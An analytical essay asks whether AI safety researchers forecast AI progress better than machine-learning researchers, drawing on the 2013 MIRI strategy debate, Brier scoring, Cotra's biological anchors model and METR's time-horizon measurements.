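# Do AI safety researchers predict AI progress better than machine-learning researchers?

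## Who is being compared, and on what?

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and with what kind of technology. Two groups of researchers produce many of these forecasts. Machine-learning researchers build systems that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI might do harm and how to prevent it. In the early 2000s, some of them were already writing about machines that surpass people, an idea most of the field paid little attention to. Safety researchers have often claimed, or received credit for, the better view of where the technology is heading. Machine-learning researchers can reply that they know how the systems work.

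### A meeting in October 2013

On October 27, 2013, five people met to argue about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that worked on "Friendly AI", a superhuman machine whose goals stay good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, explained and defended its approach. Their critics were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, Dario Amodei, a post-doc in biophysics at Stanford, and Holden Karnofsky, co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell. MIRI later published a list of the disagreements, which Steinhardt drafted and Yudkowsky amended. MIRI also edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

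One dispute was over a question-answering program that Steinhardt described. It would understand English, turn a question into a logical and probabilistic form, consult a large database and reply, with no goals of its own. He and Amodei found such a system relatively plausible. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible but would take "an additional 50 years" beyond the time needed for Friendly AI. He expected people and AI systems to build advanced AI together, and he did not see how a machine without goals could help design anything. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that programmers already got help from tools without goals, such as compilers and proof assistants.

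Steinhardt and Amodei were probably only partly right, though chatbots that answer questions in fluent English did reach the public within ten years. Steinhardt imagined a program that would translate questions into logic and look up the answer. Language models don't work that way, and companies now train them to pursue tasks over many steps. Yudkowsky's estimate is wrong if a goal-free machine that answers questions arrives before Friendly AI, but whether today's chatbots qualify depends on what counts as a goal.

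The outcome is much clearer on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Yudkowsky said of them, "they lost, right?", and Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around". The leading AI systems of the following decade were all neural networks. Yudkowsky was criticizing an older enthusiasm for networks that nobody understood, and he made an exception for the newer "deep belief networks", which Steinhardt called a rebranding. Yudkowsky added that researchers were now happy to have methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals. Steinhardt agreed, but this view was badly wrong as a guide to the next ten years.

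Amodei called transparency, the ease with which people can see what a program is doing inside, the "linchpin point" of the argument. He and Steinhardt expected that examining the internal state of a question-answering AI would not be too hard. Yudkowsky expected a new program's internals to be opaque at first and to become partly clear only later. He was closer, and transparency was still very much an open problem ten years later. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, was among the research directions that excited them most.

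Yudkowsky also looks more accurate on a less-discussed point. MIRI lists Steinhardt as holding that AIs below human level would not have a huge impact on the development of later ones. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprinted a critic's list of facts about Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei now runs. One item was that its model Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. The significance of that share depends heavily on what "leads" means, but it is hard to reconcile with Steinhardt's expectation.

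So neither side won every comparison, and the later careers of the five do not divide them clearly into two camps either. Yudkowsky stayed with MIRI and in 2025 published a book with Nate Soares arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Muehlhauser left in 2015 for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, and went on to make grants in AI governance. Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics at Berkeley and chief executive of Transluce, a lab he co-founded, according to Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. Karnofsky co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, then spent time at the Carnegie Endowment, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic that January. He works there on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of more capable models.

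### The two groups, and the people in both

A safety researcher is someone whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI, through technical, strategic or forecasting research. Many safety researchers have never trained a large model. A capabilities researcher is a machine-learning researcher whose main work is making AI systems more capable.

A comparison can favour safety researchers unfairly if the machine-learning researchers have thought little about human-level AI. Somebody who has spent ten years improving machine translation may never have considered the question, so beating that person's off-the-cuff guess proves little. It is fairer to compare safety researchers with machine-learning researchers who don't specialise in safety but have thought seriously about how AI might reach human level. Steinhardt made a related point in 2013, when he said it would be unreasonable to judge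 newcomers to Friendly AI by their specific proposals during their first 100 hours. He said it would be just as "stupid" to compare Yudkowsky with a machine-learning researcher on writing a learning algorithm, since Yudkowsky had spent no time on that skill.

By these definitions, the 2013 meeting was an imperfect comparison of the two groups. Karnofsky said he had little background in the relevant technical subjects. MIRI described all three visitors as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They already took risks from AI more seriously than most academics. Steinhardt and Amodei are better examples of thoughtful outsiders than of average machine-learning researchers.

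The boundary has become harder to draw since then, because the same people do both kinds of work. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* credits Steinhardt with both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an early research agenda for the field (Amodei was its first author), and the design of MMLU, a widely used test of what AI systems can do. Anthropic employs many safety researchers and also sells some of the most capable models in the world. Nathan Calvin, the critic whose list thezvi reprinted, in effect asked what kind of organisation it is, citing its in-house chip team and its deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei replied with his own list, which included the company's support for California's AI safety law, SB 53, and its delay of a model called Mythos.

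Researchers also change employers and research focus. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a foundation where he had led research on the risks of advanced AI to help design Claude's character. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, shifted from capabilities towards safety late in their careers. Hinton left Google in 2023, aged 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit for safe AI design, in 2025.

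It is sensible to classify forecasters by the work they were doing when they made the forecast. Hinton's expectations in 2015 therefore count as those of a machine-learning researcher, whatever he came to think later. This still leaves a possible selection effect, because people who already expect powerful AI soon may go into safety for that reason. It also leaves differences in access, because staff of AI companies in either group can see models that the public cannot.

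### Four things to predict

"AI progress" covers several questions which people often run together. At least four are worth keeping apart:

- **Benchmark scores and milestones.** A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. A forecaster might predict the best score on MMLU at the end of next year, or the year in which an AI first wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad.
- **The date of human-level AI.** A forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive is a timeline. Ideally it gives a probability for each year instead of a single date.
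- **The technical route.** This covers the kind of system that gets there, for instance a larger language model or some design that nobody has yet invented.
- **The consequences.** These include the effects on jobs and on the pace of research, and whether people keep control of the systems.

*Big Picture AI Safety* kept most of these separate. It defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human, then asked what the first one would look like, when it would arrive, whether AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, and how probable that was. The safety experts disagreed about the technical route. Seven gave answers implying that the first human-level AI would not differ radically from language models such as GPT-4, and four leaned towards something quite different. Two of the seven wanted to concentrate on current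 models, however likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because researchers can at least study them. That is a reason for choosing a research topic and has little to do with prediction. Nobody from MIRI was available for interview, so the split among safety researchers at large may well have been wider.

Daniel Filan, one of the 17, had views on both when human-level AI might arrive and what kind of system it would be, and he could be right about one and wrong about the other. He recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and he suspected that they were now making the same mistake with language models. Yet he also thought human-level AI was possible within ten years.

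Hinton, by contrast, predicted the technical route better than the timing. He backed neural networks through decades when most of the field had given up on them, about as good a call on the route as anyone has made. When he left Google, he said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, and that he no longer thought so.

A good record of predicting benchmark scores is some evidence of general care and good sense, but much weaker evidence that a forecaster is right about, say, the probability of catastrophe. Someone can predict next year's scores by extending a line on a chart, without any opinion about where AI progress will lead. The dates of AI milestones depend on money and computing power as well as ideas. The consequences of AI depend on what companies and governments do, which machine-learning researchers are not specially trained to foresee,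 and safety researchers may not be either.

### What would count as an advantage

One group has an epistemic advantage over another if its expected accuracy is better on the same question, asked at the same time. The accuracy has to be expected because anybody can guess right once. The timing matters because forecasters in 2022 had years of results to draw on that forecasters in 2015 did not. The question also has to mean the same thing to both groups, and it may not. MIRI (2014) summarises a follow-up talk from January 2014 in which Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural and communication distance were maybe a bigger obstacle between MIRI and other researchers than any gap in reasoning.

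Worrying about the right problem, or working on it early, is different from predicting AI progress well. Karnofsky made nearly this distinction in 2013. He was sympathetic to the idea that Yudkowsky was unusually good at choosing what matters to think about, a question that even brilliant academics often don't engage with. Yudkowsky replied that there were "5 other things kind of like that", but Karnofsky and Amodei doubted those. Even if MIRI picked an important problem years before the universities did, its staff may not have had better expectations about how AI would develop.

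Amodei then raised a problem that applies to any claim of this sort. Yudkowsky's evidence that he had a rare skill was that other people proposed designs for Friendly AI without asking, as a computer security expert would, how the designs could fail. But Yudkowsky was judging those designs himself, so Amodei saw "a certain circularity" in this and asked for an example from outside Friendly AI. Yudkowsky named computer security, where people train hard in attacking their own ideas, but this example showed that others had the skill, not that he had it where they lacked it. He also said that he did not care whether he had special skills, and that he took what he observed at face value. Forecasts avoid the circularity because they can be checked against what happens instead of being judged by either party.

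### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts have to be precise to be compared, and most of what people said in 2013 was not. Amodei supposed that someone, probably Google, would "maybe within 10 or 20 years" build a system with visual abilities similar to those of the human cortex. He didn't say how to test for similarity or what probability he meant by "maybe". Yudkowsky made a claim that is easier to check. Steinhardt said he knew of nobody working on how to specify the rule by which an AI would arrive at the right goals, and Yudkowsky answered that he believed this would still be true in 30 years. That prediction has probably failed already, since the Hertz Foundation lists "reward specification and learning human values" among Steinhardt's own research topics. Yudkowsky might reply that this is not the problem he meant. He also gave no probability, so no one can measure how large any error was.

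A probability forecast states how likely an event is, where the event will clearly either happen or not. Forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance that an AI will pass some test by December, another gives 60%, and the AI passes. The first scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the AI had failed, they would have scored 0.09 and 0.36. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

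Scoring forecasts by squared error makes stating what one believes the best strategy. If the true chance of an event is *t* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *t*.

Under this formula, a single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the true chance in the example was 40%, the forecaster who said 30% was closer, but the other forecaster would still get the better score 40% of the time. Over many such questions, the better forecaster would lead by an average of 0.03 per question, and it would take 384 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for ruling out luck. Larger differences in skill take fewer questions to detect. But questions about AI are seldom independent. If AI progress is generally faster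 than expected, a forecaster who predicted slow progress will be wrong about many benchmarks at once, so twenty misses may be little more evidence than one.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If 40% of the questions on a list resolve "yes", a person who answers 40% to every question is calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. The Brier score rewards both calibration and giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

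Several studies of AI forecasts also compare the specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues first identified them in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Most of the questions in which they earned the name concerned world events a few months to a year away, such as elections and armed conflicts, so their record is better evidence of skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores than at predicting the date of human-level AI.

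## What expertise does predicting human-level AI require?

Scoring rules show who forecast well only after the event. Before it, people tend to look for somebody qualified, but Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* argued in 2021 that "no obvious job or credential" makes someone an expert on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.

He still forecast a better than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He based this on technical reports, many of them from Open Philanthropy, which he co-led by then. He listed the questions the reports tried to answer and the fields each one draws on.

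| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Are AI systems becoming more impressive over time? | AI, history of AI |
| How do AI models compare with animal and human brains? | AI, neuroscience |
| How do the abilities of AI systems compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behaviour) |
| What would it cost to train a large AI system for a difficult task, judging by past systems? | AI, curve-fitting |
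| What should one expect, knowing only how many years, researchers and dollars have gone into AI so far? | Philosophy, probability |
| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
| What was "AI hype" like in the past? | History |

AI appears in four of the seven rows, so machine-learning researchers have more of the listed expertise than neuroscientists or economists do. But each of those four questions also requires other expertise, such as neuroscience or skill at fitting curves to data. Open Philanthropy asked outside machine-learning researchers to review its report on training costs and outside economists to review its report on growth. Karnofsky then weighed the reports against each other himself.

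Karnofsky also doubted that the question suited an academic field. Political scientists study how governments and citizens interact, whereas an election forecaster only wants to know who will win. He drew a similar contrast between economists and traders. If he is right, safety researchers have no credential for predicting human-level AI either. He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, but thought it unwise to wait for a mature field to form before acting.

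### Energy companies and the climate

Karnofsky particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone. He compared it to asking solar energy companies, or oil companies, to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. Such companies have some of the relevant knowledge, but he regarded forecasting as a different activity from building things.

The comparison works well for factors outside the laboratory. Emissions depend on population, prices and laws, none of which a solar engineer studies. The date of human-level AI similarly depends on how much investors will spend on chips, which people who design neural networks have no special knowledge of. Energy companies, like AI companies, also have a financial interest in particular forecasts, but at Exxon this interest distorted the company's public statements more than its scientists' projections. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in *Science*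 in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s onwards, while the company publicly cast doubt on such predictions.

The comparison is also weaker because AI researchers build the thing whose progress they are predicting, whereas energy companies don't design the atmosphere. The researchers can reply that they know which obstacles are real. If a language model fails at long multiplication, an outsider can't easily tell whether this is a deep limit of the technology or a quirk in how the program reads digits, which somebody might fix in a week, but a researcher who has trained such models often can. In the 2013 debate at MIRI, Steinhardt knew that neural networks were thriving when Yudkowsky thought they had lost.

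This is the best reply to Karnofsky, but it is incomplete. A researcher can know that an obstacle is real without knowing how long it will last, and companies can sometimes overcome one by spending more. The reply also doesn't refute Karnofsky's claim, since he objected only to relying exclusively on AI researchers. A better test is to examine each part of a forecast and see where knowledge of building AI systems would have improved it.

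### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to report on when human-level AI would arrive. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary of her report for his blog Astral Codex Ten, the foundation probably held most of the money in AI safety, so a lot of spending could depend on her answer.

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then when somebody could afford it. Computation is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ of them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces a simpler version of the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who asked when computers would match the number of operations a human brain does each second. Cotra asked about training because a company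 has to pay to train a system before it can run it.

The model starts by estimating how many FLOP per second a computer would need to match the human brain, based on the number of connections between neurons and how often they fire. Joseph Carlsmith, in a separate report for Open Philanthropy, thought that 10¹⁵ was probably enough. This estimate mostly requires knowledge of neuroscience. Cotra also had to judge whether an artificial network would use its computation as efficiently as a brain does, which requires some knowledge of machine learning.

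Next comes the computation needed for training, and here Cotra used several "anchors" instead of one. The simplest is a human lifetime. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, and 10⁹ seconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times what GPT-3 took. GPT-3 was nowhere near human level, so people must learn far more efficiently than the machines of 2020, or start life with a great deal already in place. At the other extreme, Cotra added up the computation of all the animal brains in evolutionary history. Between the two, she imagined a network of roughly the brain's size, trained by the methods of 2020. Its training computation is roughly

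*C* = *F* × *H* × *D*

where *F* is the computation the network uses for each second of experience, *D* is the number of examples it must learn from, and *H* is the "effective horizon length", the seconds of experience in each example. For predicting the next word of a text, *H* is about one second. For learning to run a research project, it might be weeks or years, because the network would not find out sooner whether it had done well.

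This input depends heavily on machine-learning knowledge. Based on experiments at OpenAI, Cotra assumed that *D* grows as *N*⁰·⁸, where *N* is the number of adjustable connections in the network. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that *D* should grow in proportion to *N*, so a network ten times larger needs ten times as much data, rather than 6.3 times as much.

The other inputs are trends. Cotra projected that the number of FLOP a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the FLOP needed at about the same pace. She also projected how much a company would be willing to spend on one training run. Chip prices and budgets are questions for economists and industry analysts, and algorithmic progress is one for machine-learning researchers. Human-level AI becomes affordable in the year when the available computation reaches the requirement.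 Because Cotra spread her estimate of the requirement over many orders of magnitude, she got a probability for each year, with a median of about 2050.

### What went wrong with the inputs

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The 2036 figure was roughly double Cotra's 2020 estimate, and her median moved to about 2040.

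Her main reason concerned what a system must do to be transformative, not how brains work. She had assumed it must do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought automating most of machine-learning research might be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up the rest. It also seemed that systems could learn this work from short tasks, which lowers *H*. Separately, she found that her 2020 starting point for FLOP per dollar was almost ten times too low. A builder could have helped her estimate the price of computation, and probably judge what it takes to automate machine-learning research. Whether large numbers of automated researchers would transform the world is closer to an economics question.

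Readers discussing *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* all knew the Chinchilla result, but they disagreed about whether it meant human-level AI would arrive earlier or later. If human-level AI requires a network the size of the brain, needing more data pushes the date later. But one commenter pointed out that extra data is very hard for an animal to get, because it would have to live longer to collect it. Evolution may therefore have built large brains that learn from little data, and a much smaller network with plenty of data might do as well, which would make the date earlier.

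Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the model's inputs with data from 2020 to 2025. It also covers Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which allowed for AI systems speeding up AI research. Both models' figures for spending and the price of computation were fairly close, but their figure for algorithmic progress was far too low. Algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year, compared with 1.3 times in the models. Effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the models' 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap.

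The assumed growth rate can change the forecast by about a decade. If effective computation has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the increase assumed on Astral Codex Ten, it will take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for human-level AI, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test but not at a system that nobody had built. Later research found that the rate differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on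 algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

What the builders had published in 2020 would not have fixed the worst error, even though it was in the input closest to their own work. A halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, still far below 3, and using that figure unadjusted would have shortened the 22 years in the example only to 18. Some of the most useful criticism concerned the structure of the model, and spotting that kind of problem takes skill in modelling more than experience of training networks. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that an elaborate calculation could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered single values for several trends instead of ranges.

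Astral Codex Ten concludes that the model was nearly right, because correcting the growth rates brings its date to about 2030, in line with what many people now expect. This is a weak test, since those expectations may be wrong too. Correcting the growth rates may also not be enough. *Takeoff speeds update*, which reruns Davidson's model with newer data, arrives at about 2030 only after also cutting the computation required from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP, on the grounds that current systems can already do perhaps 1 to 10% of the tasks in AI research. At the growth rate it uses, about 12-fold a year, that cut moves the date almost four years earlier.

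The choice of anchor also matters more than Astral Codex Ten suggests. Dropping the highest and lowest anchors barely changes the median, because they roughly cancel out. But if *H* were a year instead of a second, the compute requirement would rise about 30-million-fold, which would take 13 years to make up at the growth rate Cotra expected, or 7 at the actual rate.

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach because he expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* defends him with an argument about rough estimates. When someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer will typically be off by a factor of less than five. This works only if every guess has some connection to the truth. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematode worms, which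 have little to do with how people became intelligent. The critique concludes from this that the process behind the guesses had lost its connection to reality, so averaging could not correct the errors.

The same critic claims that a new paradigm did arrive. From 2024, companies improved their models by letting them compute for longer before answering, a method Cotra had not modelled. Alexander considers this a change within the existing trend rather than a break from it. One commenter added that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people, so it cannot replace larger training runs. The critic is probably right about the worms. But spending and computing power grew much as Cotra projected, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that her guesses had no connection to reality.

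A forecast can also be useful without a precise date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors model, but still valued it because it helped him judge which dates were too early or too late to be plausible. An error of ten or twenty years matters less for that purpose. But the model partly failed at this too, because it gave less than a 10% chance to human-level AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

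### Extending the time-horizon trend

More recent forecasts often start from what AI systems can do instead of from the brain. Many use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and that models usually finish them much faster than people do.

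The horizon comes from a fitted curve. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

By this measure Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months, but growth has sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts the recent rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. If we round that to four months, a model would reach a horizon of a working month 15 months after Opus 4.6's release, in May 2027. With the original seven-month doubling time, it would take 27 months, until May 2028.

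Anyone can do this sum, but choosing the doubling time is harder, and knowing how companies train their models helps. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes recent gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies spent little on this at first, so they could increase their spending quickly, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large part of their computing budget. A forecaster who only fitted lines to the data would have no reason to expect a slowdown. The argument may still be wrong, because the same companies may find something else to scale up.

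The starting point is uncertain as well. METR has published some of its tasks and kept the rest private. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of only 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects the lower figure mostly reflects how much a few tasks can sway the result. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

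| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait at 4 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (main estimate) | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 4.5 | 18 months | 32 months |
| 5.3 hours (low end of interval) | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 66 hours (high end of interval) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |

On the fastest of these assumptions, some model would have reached a time horizon of one working month in July 2026, but METR's tests could not have confirmed it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. None takes longer than 30 hours. METR also has to estimate how long some tasks would take a person, and its analysis suggests that 80% of these estimates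 are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the time horizons of leading models by around 30%.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made one such extrapolation that soon went out of date. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. The leading model then stood at about five hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 more than doubled that, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her guess to over 100 hours. She knew the data as well as almost anyone and had noticed in January that growth might have sped up, but she had added only a few hours to her forecast for it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario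 *AI 2027*, made a similar adjustment. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three months after his previous forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The larger problem is that a horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks may not apply to most jobs. The tasks have clear instructions and a computer can mark them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to specify. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The human times used to measure horizons are for people new to a project, who would be slower than employees familiar with it. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If horizons for some kind of work were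 a hundred times shorter, they would lag by 6.6 doublings, which is more than two years if horizons double every four months and almost four years if they double every seven.

A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% reliability was only a little over an hour, so reaching 167 hours at that reliability takes about seven doublings instead of 3.8. Horizons are far longer on other tasks. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts horizons of years to decades at 50% reliability by the end of 2026, and hours or days at 90%.

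Cotra suspects that the measure stops working well at about this length. Five people can split up a month-long project in a way they can't split up fixing one small bug, so the project may be a bundle of shorter tasks. If so, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without much change in its underlying ability. She doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project into clean pieces could itself take two months. Whether she is right depends on how software teams work, which an experienced engineering manager might understand better than a safety researcher or someone who trains models.

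### When expert judgement deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for documenting errors in judgement, and Klein for studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. The first condition is that the environment is regular enough to provide reliable signs of what will happen. The second is that the expert has had long practice at reading those signs, with prompt and clear feedback. Firefighting and chess meet both conditions, but stock picking and long-range political forecasting do not, however confident the people doing them feel.

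For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics professionally. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better than most of the experts. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially in long-range predictions. However, politics may be harder to predict than AI, where computing power has grown smoothly for decades.

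Machine-learning researchers meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions best when they predict whether an experiment will work, because they run many experiments and often learn the results within days. The claim that people who build AI systems know which obstacles are real rests on this sort of knowledge, which deserves a lot of weight on questions about the next few months. It may be worth much less for predicting something twenty years away, since no researcher has had practice at such predictions.

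Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores and time horizons partly meet the conditions. Cotra registered predictions in December 2024 for the end of 2025, so she could check them a year later. That feedback is reasonably prompt, but someone who forecasts once a year gets only ten rounds of practice in a decade, and the pattern may change in the meantime, as the doubling time did around 2024. Forecasts of chip prices and computing budgets are in a similar position, though forecasters have longer records to draw on.

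A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive meets neither condition. It has never arrived before, so there are no known signs to look for, and feedback on the forecast may take longer than a career. In 1988 Moravec predicted it for 2010, but in 1999, before that prediction could be tested, he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg used much the same method, and in about 2000 both predicted the late 2020s. Predictions of the technical route come only slightly closer to meeting the conditions, because the field changes its main approach perhaps a few times in a working life. Hinton waited decades to find out that he had been right about neural networks.

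One commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* defends intuition with a story about a retired engineer who watches a failing machine for an hour, marks the fault with chalk, and bills almost entirely for knowing where to put the mark. On this view, good forecasting depends on similar tacit knowledge, which a 169-page report with equations cannot supply. But the engineer had presumably repaired many machines and seen each time whether the repair held. Forecasters have had no such practice with human-level AI, so other people have little reason to trust their intuitions, however strong, before the outcome is known.

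Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas a forecast from a written model can be partly checked before its date arrives. Cotra's median date was 2050, but by 2025 other people could check her figures for spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress against five years of data. They found the largest error and recalculated the date. Such checks cannot test assumptions for which there is no data in the meantime, most importantly how much computation human-level AI needs.

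## Why might safety researchers predict better, or worse?

If safety researchers are better at predicting human-level AI, the usual explanations are that they spend more time on the question, draw on a wider range of fields, are more willing to take extreme outcomes seriously, and have no career interest in any one technique. Practice can't explain an advantage, because nobody has had any at predicting human-level AI.

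### The case for an advantage

Few machine-learning researchers forecast AI progress as part of their job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and described them as experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting". A few safety researchers, such as Cotra and Kokotajlo, have worked on AI timelines for years.

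But Kahneman and Klein's condition about feedback applies here too. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) checked AI timelines against a longer list of conditions under which experts do well. AI prediction clearly met only one of them: people expect the experts to make some errors. Ten years of thinking about human-level AI may therefore make somebody more fluent and confident without making them more accurate.

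Time spent on forecasting helps more when it goes into building a model that other people can check, as Cotra did. Armstrong and Sotala recommended breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions, but found that surprisingly many predictors did neither. Time gives safety researchers less of an advantage over machine-learning researchers who have also thought seriously about human-level AI.

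Safety researchers might predict better because they read more widely than most people who train models, and, as Karnofsky points out, predicting AI progress draws on neuroscience, economics and history as well as AI. But reading about economic growth doesn't make somebody an economist, and Cotra's worst error was about machine learning. Tetlock's finding that experts with many ideas predict better than experts with one big idea could also count against some safety researchers, namely those who interpret every development through a single argument about superhuman machines, even if they take their examples from many fields.

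In the 2000s, safety researchers were probably more willing than machine-learning researchers to consider extreme outcomes, and people who won't discuss an outcome are unlikely to give it a sensible probability. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on making AI share human values as "very fringe" (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*).

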